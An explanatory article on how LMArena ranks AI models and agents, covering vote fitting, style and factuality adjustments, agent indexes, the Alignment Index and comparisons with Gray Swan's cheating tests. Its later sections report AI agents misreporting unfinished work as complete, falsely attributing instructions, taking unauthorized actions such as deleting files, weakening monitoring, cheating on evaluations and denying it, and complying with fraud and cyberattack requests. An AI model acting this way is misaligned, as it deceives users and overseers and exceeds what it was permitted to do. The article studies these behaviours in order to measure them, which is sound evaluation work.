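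### Fitting all the scores together

Arena uses this indirect evidence by calculating all the scores at once. It looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. To do this, it maximizes the sum, over all battles, of the logarithm of P(winner beats loser).

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, B beats C in 57 of 100, and A beats C in 65 of 100. The battles between A and B alone would put A 100 points ahead, and those between B and C would put B 49 points ahead. A should then lead C by 149 points and win 70 percent of their battles, but it won only 65 percent. No three scores can reproduce all these results. The best fit puts A 86 points above B, and B 36 above C. A's lead over B is smaller than the 100 points from their battles alone because A did worse than expected against C.

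The scores resemble the Elo ratings of chess players, and Arena describes them as "Elo-style", but an Elo rating changes after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more for a surprising win. The final rating depends on the order of the games, with recent ones counting most. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a model stays equally strong unless its developer changes it. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that a score fitted to all games converges to a competitor's true strength, if one exists, but a score updated game by game does not. According to the University of Michigan (2025), its researchers found that four ranking methods could give different results from the same votes.

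Ties need a separate rule, because the basic model allows only wins and losses. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* proposes estimating the chance of a tie separately and reports a significantly better fit to Arena's data.

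The scale has no natural zero, so Arena has to fix one point on it. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena gave an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a score of 1,114 and placed every other model relative to that. A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

### Which votes count

Arena gives most public models a similar chance of appearing in a battle, but its evaluation policy allows it to show new and leading models more often. Without a correction, the most frequent matchups would dominate the fit. Since July 2025 Arena has therefore given less weight to battles between models that are paired more often. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new weights make the scores less precise and produce more ties. Arena says the scores stay unbiased however it chooses the pairs, but this covers only the choice of models, because weighting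 pairs cannot correct for who votes or what they ask.

Arena also discards some votes. When many users send the same prompt, it keeps only a limited number of those battles, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. It drops votes where the user tried to make a model reveal its name, which removes under 4 percent more. In September 2025 it began to exclude users whose voting patterns suggest they choose at random.

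Some votes now come from Direct mode, where users normally talk to one model. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10 percent of these sessions into battles, and since 12 May it has counted the votes. These votes introduced two biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation so that neither inflates a model's score. Arena ranks agents separately, without relying on paired votes.

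One person can vote several times in a session, and every vote counts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70 percent of the votes it examined were the first of their session, but one session had 118 votes. Votes from one person tend to reflect the same tastes, so if Arena's formula treats them as independent, the scores look somewhat more precise than they are.

### Confidence intervals, ranks and ties

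A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different scores, so Arena publishes each score with a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the votes so far. It used to calculate this range by repeatedly drawing thousands of votes at random from its data and recalculating the scores. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same result with far less computing. After 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the interval extends at least 22 points above and below the score if there are no ties and the opponents are evenly matched. After 10,000 votes, it extends about 7 points.

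In November 2025, Arena began publishing two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by score and never shows a tie. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions a model could hold, given the confidence intervals around all the models' scores. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

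| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,500 | 1,496–1,504 | 1 | 1–2 |
| X | 1,495 | 1,489–1,501 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Y | 1,488 | 1,483–1,493 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Z | 1,470 | 1,466–1,474 | 4 | 4 |

Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Under this rule, W and X are tied. So are W and Y, because both their spreads include second place, even though W's whole interval lies above Y's. The rule is also cautious when intervals overlap. Suppose two models' scores differ by 8 points and each has an interval of 5 points either way. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is only about 7 points, so a direct test would separate the models.

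Arena says that models within 5 points of each other are statistically indistinguishable in live voting, yet the raw ranking still puts one above the other. The rank spread is therefore better for readers who want to avoid overstating small leads, but a lab with a new model has more reason to advertise the raw rank, which always puts exactly one model first.

### What outsiders can reproduce

In December 2025, LMArena released Arena-Rank, the open-source program that calculates its leaderboards. Anyone can install it, load a public file of about 140,000 votes, and get scores and confidence intervals with a few lines of code. The company also supplied an example of its adjustment for writing style. The program can also rank basketball teams or video-game players.

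Arena-Rank starts with a finished table of battles, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not Arena's decisions about which votes to remove. They also cannot rebuild the current leaderboard, because the public file holds less than 0.2 percent of the 82 million votes Arena had counted by June 2026. Arena says in its policy that the published data and code let anyone "audit our leaderboard", but the sample is too small to support that claim. In April 2026 Arena also published the full history of its leaderboards, which lets researchers follow how scores changed but not recalculate them from votes.

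Outsiders have still been able to use the public votes to test how firm the rankings are. Huang and colleagues took a file of 57,477 votes from when versions of GPT-4 led the leaderboard, and looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set would have taken far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the scores. Removing just two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

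In both of the removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets affect ratings unusually strongly because a model that leads its opponent by 400 points is expected to win 91 percent of the time. A loss therefore puts it 0.91 wins below expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

Two votes can decide first place only when the leaders' scores are almost identical, and readers lose little by treating such models as tied. But Huang and colleagues also tested ranks based on confidence intervals, and in some cases removing a small share of votes meant a model was no longer the sole leader. They looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so the result does not mean that losing two votes at random would matter. Other leaderboards in the study were less fragile. Changing the leader required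 removing 18 of 10,501 votes in Arena's web development ranking, 61 of 24,469 in its search ranking, and 92 of 3,355 in MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger, as is the selective publication of scores that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated.

### Separating style from the model

A long answer with headings and bold text can look more thorough than a short one, whatever its content. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control to estimate how much this affects votes. It added four features of the answers to the calculation, namely their length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With style control, the lead that goes into the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

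lead = score A − score B + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The calculation estimates the b values together with the scores. It can separate the two because the same model gives longer answers to some prompts than to others. If most models win more often when their answers are longer than their opponents', the calculation attributes the extra wins to length.

Suppose model A beats model B in 57 percent of battles, a lead of 50 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If that difference in length is worth 30 points across all battles, A's lead after style control is 20 points. The statistical model predicts that A would win about 53 percent of battles if their answers were equally long.

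Style control does not show that the 30 points came from superficial appeal. A longer answer may include a step that the shorter one left out, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, notes that the original work on style control could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. The adjustment removes style's effect in either case. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted score the default for its search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

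*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) addressed the problem by measuring accuracy as well. The researchers had an AI model, GLM 5.2, rate the accuracy of every answer in 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025 on a scale from 0 to 10. They then estimated how much accuracy and 13 features of style each affected the votes. Accuracy mattered most, although style also had an effect, which is evidence against the view that Arena's voters mainly reward polish. The accuracy ratings are imperfect, however. When the researchers grouped them into low, medium and high, a stronger AI judge agreed with an estimated 81 percent.

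### Adding factual accuracy

Voters rarely have time to check every claim in an answer. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced an adjustment that combines their votes with automated fact-checking. Users can switch it on for the text and search leaderboards, but it is off by default.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into claims. It keeps the claims that someone could check on the web, such as a president's age, and leaves out opinions and fiction. AI agents then search for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true, which Arena adjusts using claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

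A model does not lose for making no checkable claims. If only one answer contains such claims, Arena records a tie when they are mostly true and a loss for that answer when they are mostly false. If neither answer contains any, only the human vote counts.

Arena then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result, weighting the votes at 75 percent and the factual comparisons at 25 percent. It chose these weights so that a model would have little chance of ranking first if it was inaccurate or if people found it unhelpful.

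By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. It rated 87 percent of the claims in text battles as true. Answers in those battles averaged about five claims. If errors were spread randomly, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the actual share lower.

Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained points or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open-source models also fell. Arena found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and popularity, so voters' scores are a poor guide to how often a model gets its facts right.

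Arena and Fradkin and colleagues measured accuracy differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the latter's finding that voters value accuracy most. Fradkin and colleagues had a judge give each answer one overall accuracy rating, which would fall sharply if the answer got the main point wrong. Arena averages over all the checkable claims, so a wrong date in an aside counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the checking as "very pedantic" and gives the example of a detailed answer that is 90 percent true, which most people would find more useful than a very short one that is entirely true.

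The fact-checking also depends on AI agents, which can make mistakes. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70 percent more often than people did. That study dealt with judging which answer is better. Checking a claim against a web source leaves less room for such favouritism, but the result is still a reason to have people check the labels.

### Whose preferences the score measures

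Neither adjustment changes who votes, so the score still measures what Arena's volunteers prefer when they ask their own questions. Arena's founders argued in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that these prompts reflect real use. But people who visit a site to compare AI models probably know more about the technology than most people, and may ask about programming more often.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) show that a model's ranking can depend on who votes. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain across 22 demographic groups, and had them compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice the difference for ethnicity or political affiliation. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among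 those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one.

Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and so benefits if buyers lose confidence in volunteers. They did not measure the ages of Arena's users, and their results cannot show how far Arena's ranking is off. The two groups may not differ much on the top models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the Prolific study and had the highest average appeal among the ten models that Fradkin and colleagues compared using Arena votes.

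An average can hide large differences between voters even when they are representative. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a service that picks the best of ten models' answers to each request. Its choice beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54 percent of the time when it knew only the prompt, and 65 percent when it also knew the user's tastes. In the second case, no model supplied more than 29 percent of the chosen answers. The models are now old, but a buyer choosing for a particular group of employees has the same problem with a newer leaderboard.

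Voters' standards also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, when voters chose a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

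Voters' choices of winners stayed stable, which supports Arena's use of comparisons instead of grades. Rising standards could still affect the size of a lead if Arena counts a rejection of both answers as a tie, as its description of AutoEval suggests. In 14 pairs that Chen and colleagues could observe in both years, rejections rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. If the stronger model wins 60 percent of the other votes, that increase alone would shrink its lead from 59 points to 54.

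There is less evidence on whether voters choose the answers that experts would. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tested this on a separate site where users compare programs after running them. Two programmers with more than five years' experience each judged 470 of the comparisons without seeing the users' votes. The users agreed with one programmer 80.4 percent of the time and with the other 86.0 percent, about as often as the programmers agreed with each other (83.2 percent). This result may not extend to subjects such as drug interactions or tax rules, because users can run a program to see whether it works but usually can't test an answer on those subjects.

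Arena responded to doubts about expertise by launching a separate ranking, Arena Expert, in November 2025. It uses only the 5.5 percent of prompts with the deepest reasoning and the most specific requests. Arena also introduced rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine. In LMArena's December 2025 analysis, *Studying the Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.1 on general prompts, 1,460 to 1,465, but led on expert prompts, 1,545 to 1,440. A lead of 105 points means that Opus should win about 65 percent of their battles on expert prompts.

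Arena infers expertise from the prompt and does not check the voter's qualifications. A difficult question about contract law may come from a lawyer, or from a student who copied it from an exam and cannot judge the answers. The expert ranking uses only 5.5 percent of the prompts, so its confidence intervals are about four times as wide as those of the general ranking. They are narrow enough to separate Opus from Grok, but Arena would need roughly 18 times as many battles across the whole site for the expert ranking to separate two models 10 points apart as clearly as the general ranking does.

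## How Arena evaluates agents, including their honesty

Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents, the models that carry out longer tasks in Agent Mode, using records of their work rather than battles. The Alignment Index, added in October, draws on similar records.

A battle works well for short answers, which a user can read and compare, but badly for larger projects, such as the website of live sports listings that was among those people have brought to Agent Mode. Two agents would make different decisions from the first step, so the user would have to answer questions from both, correct both sets of mistakes and test both websites. The vote would show which website the user preferred, but not whether the other agent had failed completely or had left one broken link after an hour of good work.

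Running two agents also doubles the cost. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a coding-agent leaderboard dated 22 November, lists a median task for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as taking one hour and costing $33.11.

### Five signals from one session

In Agent Mode, a single agent works on the user's task, and Arena looks for signs of success and failure in the session record. The first version of the method, which Arena published on 4 June, combined five signals.

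| Signal | What Arena looked for |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on the task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting a mistake |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after a failed one before a command ran without error |
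| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist |

Bash runs typed commands on a computer. Arena ignored Bash commands that failed because of a fault in the computer environment, and it added a penalty if the agent gave up after an error. Tool hallucination covered invented tool names and garbled requests that produced a meaningless name.

Arena could read the bash and tool signals from the computer's records, regardless of what the user thought of the work. The other signals depended on what users noticed and whether they reacted. A user who downloaded a finished spreadsheet and left without commenting gave Arena no evidence about confirmed success, praise or steerability.

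The post also described one week of use, in which users gave agents 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. The agents made about 2 million tool calls, including about 936,000 bash commands and 275,000 web searches. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5 percent of tasks, followed by research at 10.8 percent. In about a quarter of the sessions, the agent used no tools and so did only what an ordinary chatbot could do. More than 3,400 sessions involved very long chains of tool calls, and most of those were for coding or debugging.

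### Random assignment and net improvement

Arena assigns a model to each session at random so that it can compare success rates fairly. If users chose their own agents, people with difficult tasks might pick the strongest model, which would then fail more often than a weaker model with easy tasks. With random assignment, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks over many sessions, so lasting differences in the results come from the models.

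Arena calls this method causal tracing. It treats an agent as a set of parts that Arena could vary separately, such as the main model, the tools and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). In June Arena varied only the main model, so the ranking shows how models perform in Arena's own harness. A business that uses a different harness may get different results. In September Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

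Arena reports each model's effect as its "net improvement":

net improvement = success rate with this model − average success rate of all models

The average counts every model equally. If three models succeed in 60, 50 and 40 percent of their tasks, the average is 50 percent and their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points.

Arena has to adjust the average when it assigns some models more often than others. If the best of the three models receives 600 of 1,000 sessions, the middle one 300 and the worst 100, together they succeed 55 percent of the time, and the best model appears only 5 points better than average. Arena corrects this by weighting each session by the inverse of its model's chance of assignment. A session with the best model, which had a 60 percent chance, counts as 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 sessions, and a session with the worst, which had a 10 percent chance, counts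 as 10. This gives all three models equal weight and returns the average to 50 percent.

A model's net improvement also depends on its competitors. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 70 percent, the average rises to 55 and the others drop to +5, −5 and −15, although they work as well as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its high setting, led Arena's first agent leaderboard with a net improvement of 10.7 percent. In a leaderboard of 49 models dated 13 August, Arena (2026) put the same version at 7.73 percent, behind several newer models. The new competitors probably explain much of this drop. Changes in what users asked for may also have contributed, because Arena gives recent sessions more weight.

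Arena calculated a separate net improvement for each signal and averaged the five for the overall ranking. A model 10 points above average on confirmed success and 10 below on tool hallucination would gain nothing overall from those two signals. Most users would surely accept a few calls to missing tools in exchange for more finished work, so a buyer could learn more from the separate signals than from the combined rank.

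### How the signals changed by November

Random assignment keeps a comparison fair only if Arena counts every session, or leaves sessions out for reasons unrelated to the model. Two of the June signals did not meet this condition. Arena measured steerability only after a user had corrected the agent, and bash recovery only after a command had failed, and both situations arise less often with a better model.

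Under the June definition, a model that made 20 mistakes in 100 replies and fixed 18 of them when corrected would have a steerability of 90 percent. A model that made only 4 mistakes in 100 replies and fixed 2 would have a steerability of 50 percent, even though it would be much less trouble to work with. Arena acknowledged the problem on 30 September and began to score every reply it could judge, so that getting something right the first time counted in a model's favour. Repeated corrections still lower a model's score more than a single correction that it resolves at once.

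On 12 October Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, the number of failures per command. It also replaced the simple rules it had used to identify failures, which had mistaken empty search results for errors and missed real errors hidden inside chains of commands. An AI judge now reads each command and decides what it was for, whether it failed and why. Many models changed position as a result. The new measure is more sensible, but it depends on an AI model's judgment instead of fixed rules.

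Arena's next update, on 18 November, introduced the Agent Arena Index, which scores each model in points instead of a percentage. Four days later, Arena had separate indexes for work, coding and chat alongside the Alignment Index. The coding index covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. It listed four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Tool hallucination was no longer listed, and task completion appeared in place of confirmed success.

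Index points look like the Arena scores that come from battles, but they mean something different. In the coding index, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 1,487 points to 1,380, but readers can't convert that lead into a chance of winning because these agents never fought any battles. Fable came second on task completion, with 1,338 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1,346, so its overall lead over Sonnet came entirely from the other signals. Sonnet, at $8.38 for the median task, may be the better choice for someone who mainly wants finished code.

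### Failures that users do not notice

An agent can gain approval by hiding its failures. Suppose an honest agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and admits that it could not finish the other 30. A less honest agent completes 60 and reports success on all 100. If users notice only half of the second agent's 40 failures, and every user clicks either approve or disapprove, the honest agent gets 70 approvals and the dishonest one gets 80.

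Arena reported that by June it had seen agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete when they could have pointed out what was missing. It called this "bluffing". It also found that agents that pushed back against a user usually gave in under further pressure.

Asking the agent whether it did the work properly is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that it has since found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute warns that a model can seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

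The Alignment Index, which Arena published on 8 October, is an attempt to count such failures directly. It covers 27 models and more than 90,000 sessions, and it measures three kinds of failure:

- An unauthorized action is something the agent does without the user's permission, such as deleting files.
- False attribution is misreporting what someone said, as when an agent defends a change by citing an instruction that the user never gave.
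- Deceptive completion is claiming to have done work that the agent did not do, such as a check it never ran.

An AI judge reads the record of a session and compares it with a rubric that defines each type of failure. People review the judge's work. Unlike a user who sees only the agent's final message, the judge can examine every command the agent ran. If the agent wrote that all tests had passed, the judge can look for the command that ran them and read the output.

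Deceptive completion does not prove that an agent meant to deceive anyone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes ordinary errors, in which a model accidentally gives false information, from strategic misalignment, in which it conceals information or exploits a loophole to reach a goal. An agent could write the same false sentence because it lost track of a long task or because it was covering up a failed test. Either would mislead the user, but a developer would have to fix the two problems differently.

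### What the Alignment Index found

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 87.9, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.2 and Grok 4.7 scored 82.7 (higher is better). Arena placed all three among the highest-scoring models and found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next.

The half-point difference between Opus and Grok is probably too small to matter. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly over the 27 models, each would have about 3,300. If the scores behave roughly like percentages of sessions, chance alone could then produce a difference of almost 2 points between two equally good models. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is larger than that.

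Deceptive completion occurred in about 10 percent of sessions on average, but in 48 percent of code debugging sessions. Debugging made up 8.9 percent of tasks in the week that Arena described in June. If that share still held, debugging would account for more than 40 percent of deceptive completions, and the rate in other sessions would be about 6 percent.

Debugging gives an agent many occasions to make a false claim, because every repair raises the question of whether it worked. Such claims are also unusually easy to catch. A judge can see from the record that an agent never ran the repaired program, but can't as easily see that it skimmed a market report it claims to have studied. Some of the gap between debugging and other work may therefore come from differences in what the judge can detect.

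Unauthorized actions appeared in about one in eight sessions of 20 or more messages. Even a 0.7 percent chance per message would produce that rate over 20 messages, and a rate of nearly one in four over 40. Such actions matter more as agents gain access to users' other accounts. Since August 2026, users have been able to connect Agent Mode to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and the agent can send its changes there directly.

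An independent study found much lower rates by counting only severe cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from the researchers' own use. It reports severe "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done and concealing errors, in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions. In about 1.9 percent, possibly including some of the same sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission.

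The two studies can both be right, because a judge told to record any false claim of completion will find more cases than a judge told to record only severe ones. The 48 percent figure does not mean that half of all debugging sessions end in serious harm.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its results for different models are not reliably comparable, because each model had worked on a different, non-random part of the transcript data. Arena can avoid this problem if it randomly assigned the sessions in the Alignment Index, as it did for its main agent ranking.

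### How reliable the judge is

Arena's September finding that AI judges favour their own answers is a reason to be careful with the Alignment Index too. A model acting as a judge would choose its own answer 70 percent more often than people do, for example in 68 of 100 comparisons instead of 40.

Even with a rubric, a judge could be more lenient with familiar reasoning or phrasing. For example, two models might each falsely claim to have completed a task in 10 percent of sessions, with the second model coming from the judge's own family. If the judge misses one in ten of the first model's false claims and three in ten of the second's, the measured rates are 9 and 7 percent, and the second model looks more honest only because of the judge's leniency.

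Human review can correct such a bias if the reviewers read enough sessions from every model, including sessions the judge didn't flag. Reviewers who read only flagged sessions can remove false accusations but won't find the failures the judge missed. Reviewers also need the full record of each session, because someone who reads only the conversation sees no more than the original user did.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) says that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable for detecting reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while violating its purpose. Efroni instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Arena can't do this with its users' tasks, because nobody knows beforehand where the shortcuts are.

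A judge could also test the finished work instead of reading about it. Arena reported in a November study that judges evaluated applications better when they operated them as a user would. Such a judge could press a button that the agent claimed to have built and see whether anything happened.

Users' choice of tasks also limits what the Alignment Index can show. Random assignment gives each model a fair share of those tasks, but the tasks may not resemble the work of a hospital or a bank. People have reason to keep their most sensitive files off a free public site, and an agent has fewer ways to do damage in a new hobby project than in a company's main database. The index is therefore better evidence of which agents behave well on Arena than of how often an agent will misbehave elsewhere.

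### Why Gray Swan's results for Grok differ

One of Arena's top models got a very different result on another public test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The average was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were half a point apart on the Alignment Index.

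*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The small number of scenarios makes the results imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but its upper end is still far below Grok's result, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

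*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming, and found a general factor that explained much of the variation. Models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others. Grok did well on one test of good behaviour and badly on another, so its result needs a more specific explanation.

Part of the explanation is what each test counts. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Arena's judge would probably call that an unauthorized action. But most Arena sessions have no scoring program to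 tamper with, because the user decides whether the work is good.

The tests also differ in how often an agent can cheat. Gray Swan's scenarios are built to reveal cheating, while many Agent Mode users ask for a summary or a simple web page. If, for illustration, one Arena session in 20 offered a tempting shortcut and the models responded as they did in Gray Swan's test, Grok would cheat in about 2.5 percent of all sessions and Opus in 0.2 percent. The gap between them would shrink from 47 percentage points to just over 2, and Grok could make up for it by making fewer false claims in ordinary work.

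Experiments on groups of agents show that the setting can strongly affect such rates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. An agent on Arena normally works for one person and sees no teammates, so these rates do not apply to it. They do make it less surprising that a model can look trustworthy in one test and unreliable in another.

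Arena's method may also miss some of what Gray Swan catches. Gray Swan's scenarios define in advance which files are off limits, while Arena's judge has to infer from a conversation what the user would have allowed. If Grok's violations are hard to recognize in ordinary sessions, its score on the Alignment Index is too high.

Gray Swan's result is the more useful warning for a company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised on shared systems, because the agent will sooner or later come across a harmful shortcut. The Alignment Index is more informative about everyday use with a person supervising. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that labs cannot train on them. It pays for its public tests itself, though like Arena it also sells private evaluations to developers.

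### Arena's test of dangerous requests

On 3 December Arena published a ranking that uses a method closer to Gray Swan's. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes it as a preview of an agent safety leaderboard. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model ought to refuse, and selected 735 that involved cyberattacks, fraud or privacy violations. It then gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection or real accounts. Other AI models judged whether the agent had helped.

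The agents complied in about 15 percent of the runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6 percent, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4 percent. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 percent. Requests involving fraud succeeded 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for those involving cyberattacks.

Arena also counted how often a model complied at least once in five attempts. The average was 28.8 percent, and for M3.1 Flash it was 68.3 percent. Five attempts give a model more chances to comply. The tests did not try to wear the model down, so they don't support 凤凰网's interpretation that a model's defences loosen when someone keeps asking. If every request had the same 44.2 percent chance of success with M3.1 Flash on each run, about 95 percent would have succeeded at least once. The actual 68.3 percent means that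 the model consistently refused some requests and repeatedly accepted others, so a developer could start by finding out what the accepted ones have in common.

An agent's first step strongly predicted whether it would comply. Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9 percent of runs, compared with 2.1 percent for those that began with a written reply. An agent about to refuse naturally starts by writing, so this does not show that making agents write first would make them safer. In 29.5 percent of cases, an agent had already acted before it refused, which a judge reading only the final message would have missed.

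The first edition left out closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it can't settle the disagreement over Grok. Arena plans to test closed models next with the same method.

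## Whether paying labs can influence the ranking

No published evidence shows that a lab has paid Arena to raise a model's score. But a lab could improve its model's ranking without Arena altering any scores. It could test many versions of the model and release the one that scores best, train on data from Arena's users, or get people to cast false votes. Payment is relevant to the first two methods because Arena's customers buy private tests and receive samples of users' feedback.

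Labs have a strong motive to rank well. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) puts the image model's rank in the headline and reports a 79-point gain over the previous version. Microsoft is also an Arena customer, so it has paid the company whose ranking it advertises.

### Buying a better score

Arena's rules don't allow a lab to secretly pay for extra points, which would be the crudest form of influence. The company promises to score every public model by the same method, free of charge, and to publish the result of any public test it starts.

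Arena has a reason to keep that promise because its customers compete with each other. Its scores measure only differences between models, so raising OpenAI's score would put Google and xAI, which are also customers, at a disadvantage. A lab that discovered such a favour could stop buying tests. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that even the appearance of bias could hurt Arena, because its business depends on buyers believing that nobody can buy a place on the leaderboard.

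This protects paying labs more than non-paying ones, because a university group whose model loses a few points has no contract to cancel. Outsiders also can't check for small distortions, because Arena publishes too few votes for anyone to rebuild the leaderboard. The lack of evidence is therefore less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

Payment could also matter because Arena's capacity is limited. Arena offers private tests "subject to our system's constraints", and when many labs want them at once, it has a reason to first serve the customers it has promised a delivery date. It has not said how it divides its capacity.

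### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A lab that can run more tests has more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the typical size of the random error after about 1,200 votes. Some versions will score above their true strength and others below it. On average, the best of the ten will look about 15 points better than it is:

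1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This average rises slowly as the number of draws increases.

| Equally good versions tested | Average advantage of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh of Cohere and colleagues investigated how often labs had this opportunity. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles in early 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of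 43. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference paper attributes the 27 versions only to "one provider."

The researchers acknowledged that Cohere trains models that compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than models from larger labs.

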